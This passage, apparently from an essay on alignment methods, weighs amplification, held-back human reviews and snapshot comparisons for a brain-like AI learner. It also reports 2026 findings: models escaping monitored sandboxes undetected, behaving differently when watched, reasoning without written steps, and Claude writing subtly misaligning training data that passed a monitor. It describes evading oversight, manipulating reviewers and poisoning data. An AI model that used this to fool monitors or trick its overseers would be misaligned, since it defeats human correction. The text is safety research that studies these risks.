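Their main example is an AI that designs a transport system for a city. If the AI knows nothing about people and its design looks good to them, that is decent evidence the design is good. If it has a model of what people approve of, the design may look good because the AI fitted it to their approval. They compare this with a student who studies past tests instead of the subject. They also think modelling people is very close to manipulating them, since a good model of people shows what mistakes they make and what they overlook. Mundane bugs become more dangerous too, because an AI that mistakenly pursues the opposite of its goal does less harm if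 the goal was solving puzzles than if it was satisfying human preferences. A sufficiently detailed model of a person might itself be able to suffer.

They admit that human models are hard to avoid, because most useful tasks involve what people want. An upbringing surely can't avoid them, since a learner can't care about people without having some idea of them. But the idea of Hugh that a learner forms in a few dozen conversations is very different from a working model of Hugh that it can practise on a million times. Limiting that practice would help, for instance by never letting the learner put the same request to the model in many different wordings. The staff should also leave some colleagues out of the modelling altogether, so that someone whose reactions the learner has not rehearsed can judge the result.

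### Helping a person judge instead of replacing them

Models of Hugh also stop being useful once the learner can outwit Hugh. Byrnes objects that in a tower of AIs, each steering the next, the AI at the base would already have to be safe. He also doubts that an AI could follow the thoughts of an equally capable one, even if the AI doing the following ran 1,000 times faster. If developers had a safe AI, he thinks they would probably do better to use it directly on human problems.

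*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes a way to train an AI on questions that are too hard for a person to judge alone. The person breaks such a question into easier ones, gives those to several copies of the current AI, and combines the answers. The AI then learns to produce the combined answer by itself, which makes its copies better assistants for the next, harder round. The hope is that the first AI is too weak to do much harm and that every later one learns from a person with AI help.

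This could let staff do much more in the time they have. Suppose Hugh wants to know whether the learner kept its promises last year. One assistant could list the promises, others could each trace what happened to one promise, and Hugh would read the summary and look into the doubtful cases. He might answer the question in ten minutes instead of spending days reading.

Using many copies also deals well with random failures, as asking a question several times does, provided that good assistants can recognise one another's good answers. Christiano points out in *Universality and security amplification* that it doesn't deal well with consistent failures. If a clever argument would persuade one copy to sabotage the work, it would persuade the other copies too.

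His remedy is to break every question into pieces too simple to contain such an argument. He estimates that ten people, each writing a test question every 30 seconds, could produce about 2 million a year, and that with some deliberate searching these would be as informative as 100 million random ones. If none of those misled a careful person, he would feel fairly safe relying on questions that simple.

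A drawback of amplification is that some abilities are lost when a task is split up. Christiano gives the example of translation, which gets worse if no translator ever sees the whole sentence. Many judgements about conduct also require seeing the whole. Whether a remark was kind can depend on a friendship that goes back years, and an assistant who sees only the remark can't tell. Amplification therefore looks more useful for establishing what the learner did than for deciding whether it was right, which people who know the whole story would still have to do.

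There is also little evidence from people so far. In the first experiments an algorithm replaced human judgement, and Christiano and Amodei wrote that later versions would probably include human feedback. A team raising a learner could test the method on records from a short trial run. Some reviewers would judge episodes with assistants, and others would judge the same episodes slowly and alone. If the two groups disagreed mostly in one direction, the assistants would be adding a consistent error.

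## Checking the learner's values with human time held back

Labels, the learned reward and human models all shape the learner, so it may agree with them only because it was trained to. To find out whether the upbringing has worked, staff need human judgements that were not used in it. The running example sets aside 50 hours for these checks.

### Why a judgement stops being a test

The essay *validating against a misalignment detector is very different* uses invented numbers to illustrate the problem. A developer has a list of ideas for training an aligned AI, meaning one that wants what its makers intended, but only 10% of the ideas work. The developer also has a test that 90% of aligned AIs pass and 90% of misaligned ones fail. The test is easy to get around because every misaligned AI that fails it closely resembles another misaligned AI that passes.

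If the developer trains the AI to pass the test, training will probably turn a detectably misaligned AI into an undetectably misaligned one, and the chance that the AI is aligned will stay at about 10%. Suppose the developer instead saves the same test until training is over, throws away any AI that fails, and starts again with another idea. Out of 100 AIs, 9 of the 10 aligned ones pass and so do 9 of the 90 misaligned ones, so an AI that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned.

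Only 18 AIs in 100 pass, so a developer who starts again after each failure would need between five and six attempts on average. In the running example, that would take about 52 days of computing and 280 hours of live contact. A second, independent test of the same quality would raise the chance of alignment to 90% but double the number of attempts. Such a test would also be hard to find, since the same seven people reading the same records would probably miss the same faults.

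The essay's numbers may also be too optimistic. Even by its own calculation, if 1% of ideas work and aligned AIs are only twice as likely to pass, the test raises the chance of alignment from 1% to 2%. One reader objected that training ideas probably succeed or fail together, so trying another one helps less. A reply, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, argues that ordinary training objectives already contain many rough measures of alignment, and that some measures are better used in training and others held back. That seems right, and it fits a plan that trains on 24,000 labels and holds back a few hundred reviews.

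Keeping the checks separate from training is harder than it sounds. A team whose learner fails will want to know why and will change something before the next attempt, and each change passes a little information from the checks into the training. The essay acknowledges that developers can overfit to a test this way, though in practice much less than by training on it directly. Staff can limit the leak by fixing the pass mark in advance and having reviewers report only the overall result. If they use a review to correct the learner, they should stop counting it as a check.

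### What 300 clean reviews can show

A review that uses the held-back time takes longer than the minute allotted to a label, because the reviewer also has to look up the context. At ten minutes per review, 50 hours is enough for 300 reviews.

Suppose staff pick 300 episodes at random and find nothing wrong in any of them. If the learner misbehaves in a share p of its episodes, the chance that n reviews are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the clean record leaves reasonably plausible:

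(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If 300 reviews find no failures, staff can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%.

That is a weak guarantee for a system that a developer plans to copy. If a thousand copies each handled 100 episodes a day, a 1% limit on the failure rate would allow 1,000 failures daily. The table shows how much a tighter limit would cost, assuming that reviewers cost $50 an hour.

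| Upper limit on failure rate | Failures allowed per million episodes | Clean reviews needed | Staff hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 299 | 50 | $2,500 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 2,995 | 499 | $25,000 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 29,956 | 4,993 | $250,000 |
| 0.001% | 10 | 299,572 | 49,929 | $2.5 million |

A limit of 0.01% takes ten times as many hours as the example's entire staff budget, or about two and a half years of one person's work. A large developer could still afford it, and a hundred reviewers could finish in 50 hours, so this is one of the few places where spending more money can save time.

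These figures assume that the reviewers find no failures. A single failure in 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%. They also assume that reviewers notice every failure they look at. If reviewers notice only two failures in three, the limit is 1.5% instead of 1%. If the learner can hide its failures from them completely, a clean record is no evidence that it has few. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, similarly treats its counts of models cheating on its evaluations as lower bounds, because the program it uses to spot cheating may miss some attempts.

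A bad learner can also pass the check by luck. One that misbehaves in one episode in a thousand has a 74% chance of a clean record over 300 reviews. For one that misbehaves in one episode in a hundred, the chance is only 5%, but if the team keeps adjusting the training and checking again, the chance of at least one clean record in five attempts is 22%.

### Situations outside the sample

The rule of three applies only to the kinds of episodes that staff could have drawn. If the learner has never had an opportunity to take control of something important while unobserved, no number of random reviews will show what it would do. Even if such an opportunity came up once in 10,000 episodes, 300 reviews would have about a 3% chance of including one.

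Staff therefore have to stage some situations, using copies of a snapshot so that the learner doesn't remember them. Dividing the 300 reviews among ten kinds of situation leaves 30 for each, which can show at best that the failure rate in each kind is below about 10%. But a program can check the results of some staged tests, such as whether the learner took money that wasn't its own. Staff could run those tests thousands of times and save their hours for judging unclear cases and inventing situations.

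Some faults show up only when episodes are compared. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, the AI researcher Owain Evans described asking the language model Claude how likely the AI investment bubble was to burst. Claude gave lower estimates when the user mentioned possibly investing in Anthropic, the company that makes it, but not when the user mentioned Google or OpenAI. Staff could find such a bias in the learner by running the same moment several times and changing only who stands to benefit.

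A sample spread evenly over 20 subjective years mostly tests a younger learner than the one about to be released, so staff should take most of the reviews from the end of the run. They should also pause the learner while they work. Seven people need about seven hours to get through 50 hours of reviews, and a learner left running would age ten subjective months in that time. A pause at the end adds little delay, but the learner keeps learning once it resumes, so the results start to go out of date and some of the checking has to happen after release.

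### Cannell's judging panels

*LOVE in a simbox is all you need* uses human judgement almost only for testing. Cannell wants to see what agents do when their choices matter enough to others to provoke strong opinions. The designers of the simulated world steer agents into these situations. Random panels of people watch and score the agents, and can also search the agents' past and present thoughts. None of the scores reach the agents. Staff combine the scores and train narrow AI models to predict them, so that the panels' judgement can cover far more of the agents' lives.

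Cannell's most ambitious test comes at the end of a simulated history, when one agent has won great magical power. It can either give up its own life to bring back all the other agents and give them lasting power, or rule forever at their expense. He also suggests copying the losing agents out of several finished worlds and asking which world they would rather live in. That would use no human time, and the answers would come from those who had to live with the winner's decisions.

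He expects scores to go up and down as agents grow, since selfish children can become generous adults, so one bad result shouldn't rule out a design. Most agents would live and die inside the simulation, and the developer would then raise a new agent from a design that had scored well.

The narrow models are safer than a learned reward because the agents don't train on the models' scores and so don't search for their errors. But the developer still chooses designs by those scores, and after many rounds could end up with one that the models overrate. A final panel whose judgements had never trained a model would guard against that. In the running example, the larger obstacle is that 300 reviews are far fewer than the roughly 2,000 comparisons that reward models needed in the experiments of Gao, Schulman and Hilton. Staff could train the narrow models on the 24,000 labels instead, but those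 models would then share whatever errors the labels had taught the learner.

Cannell's plan depends on agents not knowing that anyone is judging them. An agent that expects a reward in the afterlife has a reason to behave well whatever it wants, and the judges can't tell whether it is sincere without inspecting its mind, which takes a lot of resources. He therefore considers designing the agents' beliefs a bigger challenge than preventing their escape. Human societies have often come to believe in divine judgement, but he takes some encouragement from Confucianism and Greek philosophy. If the agents can't be kept from such beliefs, he would give them a religion whose rules have nothing to do with kindness.

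The obvious objection is that this ignorance can't last. An AI released into the real world would learn about computers, and probably about its own origins. It would meet humans, perhaps for the first time, and have opportunities that no simulated villager had. Kindness to neighbours in a village is some evidence of how it would treat us, but not much evidence of what it would do after discovering that the village was a test. Cannell hopes to train agents that help others, whoever they are, and varied worlds could test how far that extends, but they couldn't include the experience of leaving the simulation for good.

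Very different motives can also produce good behaviour. In *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* (2022), Byrnes thinks that brain-like AIs with a thousand different reward functions could have a thousand wildly different sets of desires and yet all act alike for a while, because almost any goal is easier to reach with allies, knowledge and resources. Cannell's final choice addresses this well because the winner no longer needs anybody's help when it decides. But each world yields only one such decision, so by the rule of three, a developer would need 300 worlds, all with generous winners, to show that fewer than 1% of winners would choose to rule.

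Reading the agents' thoughts would help if people could understand them. Byrnes supports trying to listen in on an AGI's inner monologue, and would like to make it think in words as much as possible. He doubts that this can provide a strong guarantee, because his own monologue is full of terms he has made up, and the same words go with very different thoughts on different occasions.

In an upbringing, where people do visit and correct the learner, staff could honestly tell it that they will review some of its life and never discuss the results with it. It then couldn't adapt to particular verdicts, but it would have a reason to behave well all the time, which is the same problem as belief in divine judgement. To see how it acts when it feels sure that nobody is watching, staff would have to mislead it, at least in copies. A few such tests seem worth doing, but the learner may trust its makers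 less if it finds out.

### Comparing the learner with an earlier snapshot

Staff can compare the learner with an earlier snapshot of it, which stays fixed. They put the snapshot and the present learner in the same situation and ask reviewers, who don't know which is which, whose conduct was better.

Small changes take a lot of staff time to detect. If the learner and an older snapshot of it behave equally well, reviewers should prefer each about half the time. To have an 80% chance of noticing that reviewers now prefer the older snapshot 60% of the time, staff would need about 194 comparisons, which would take 32 of their 50 hours at ten minutes each. They would also need to compare the learner with a snapshot from several years back, because a slow decline might never show up between neighbouring snapshots. Staff could also examine the learner's internal activity. Narrow fine-tuning can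 leave traces in a language model's internal activity even when it processes unrelated text, so a change in the learner might be detectable there before it affected behaviour.

Comparing the learner with the snapshot can reveal changes, but it will miss any fault the snapshot already had. Reviewers also have to decide whether a change is an improvement.

The snapshot could do some of the reviewing. Byrnes has considered starting up a saved copy from time to time and giving it a veto over some of what the later AGI does. This would save a lot of human time, because the copy can run as fast as the learner. He calls it a reasonable idea, maybe even a good one, but worries that the later AGI might work out how to trick or manipulate the earlier one. He also worries that the later AGI might have changed for the better, in which case the earlier one would be holding it back.

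If staff choose an older copy, they ease one of the two doubts but worsen the other. A copy from last month is nearly as clever as the learner and harder to fool than an older one, but it probably shares any fault the learner has developed. A copy from ten years ago may predate the fault, but it has the understanding of a ten-year-old and might veto a painful truth that the adult learner was right to tell.

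A disagreement between the two could instead prompt a call to a person. That keeps an immature copy from blocking real progress, as long as disagreements are rare enough for people to handle. If the learner makes 10.5 million decisions and the copy objects to one in a thousand, staff would need 1,750 hours to review the objections, compared with 17.5 hours if it objects to one in 100,000. Calling a person only when the two disagree also wouldn't help if the learner had persuaded the copy, because the copy would not object. Staff should therefore also review some of the decisions on which the two agreed.

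### Evidence from 2026

No one can run these checks on a brain-like AGI, but recent work on language models suggests how much similar checks can detect. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), a report from AISI, calls an AI agent monitorable to the extent that somebody can catch it doing something undesirable. In AISI's tests of models before release, many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

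The Chinese news site ifeng Tech (凤凰网科技) reports in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had managed only six-minute problems. AISI also told models to try to escape simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the attempts it made, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of the runs, and AISI was testing a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off. The result is evidence of what the model can do when told to, but little evidence of what it would choose to do.

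AISI also found that models sometimes behave differently when someone is monitoring them. This finding matters more for the held-back reviews than the sandbox result does. If the learner does the same, 300 clean reviews put an upper limit on its failure rate only for times when it thinks someone may be watching.

OpenAI researchers report in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that models get better at reasoning without writing it down as they get better at predicting text, so the trend may be hard to avoid. They expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning. A brain-like learner would not need to write down its reasoning, so its staff would have to rely even more on its behavior and on whatever they could read from its internal activity.

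Checking everything that goes into the learner might avoid some of this, but data can look harmless to a screening program and still teach bad behaviour. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) showed this at Anthropic in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*. They told a Claude model to write training data that would make a small research model misaligned and still pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses. They let Claude practise against the monitor, and after enough attempts it succeeded. The contest was deliberately one-sided, the monitor is only one of several defences, and nobody deployed the resulting models.

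The learner will take in books, recordings and perhaps a million conversations with human models, far more than people could read. Screening this material is worthwhile, but a clean result can't replace tests of the learner itself. The monitor in the experiment also failed because Claude could keep trying until it passed, which is the problem the held-back hours are meant to prevent. Staff should therefore keep the reviews, and any program trained on them, away from every AI that writes or selects what the learner reads.
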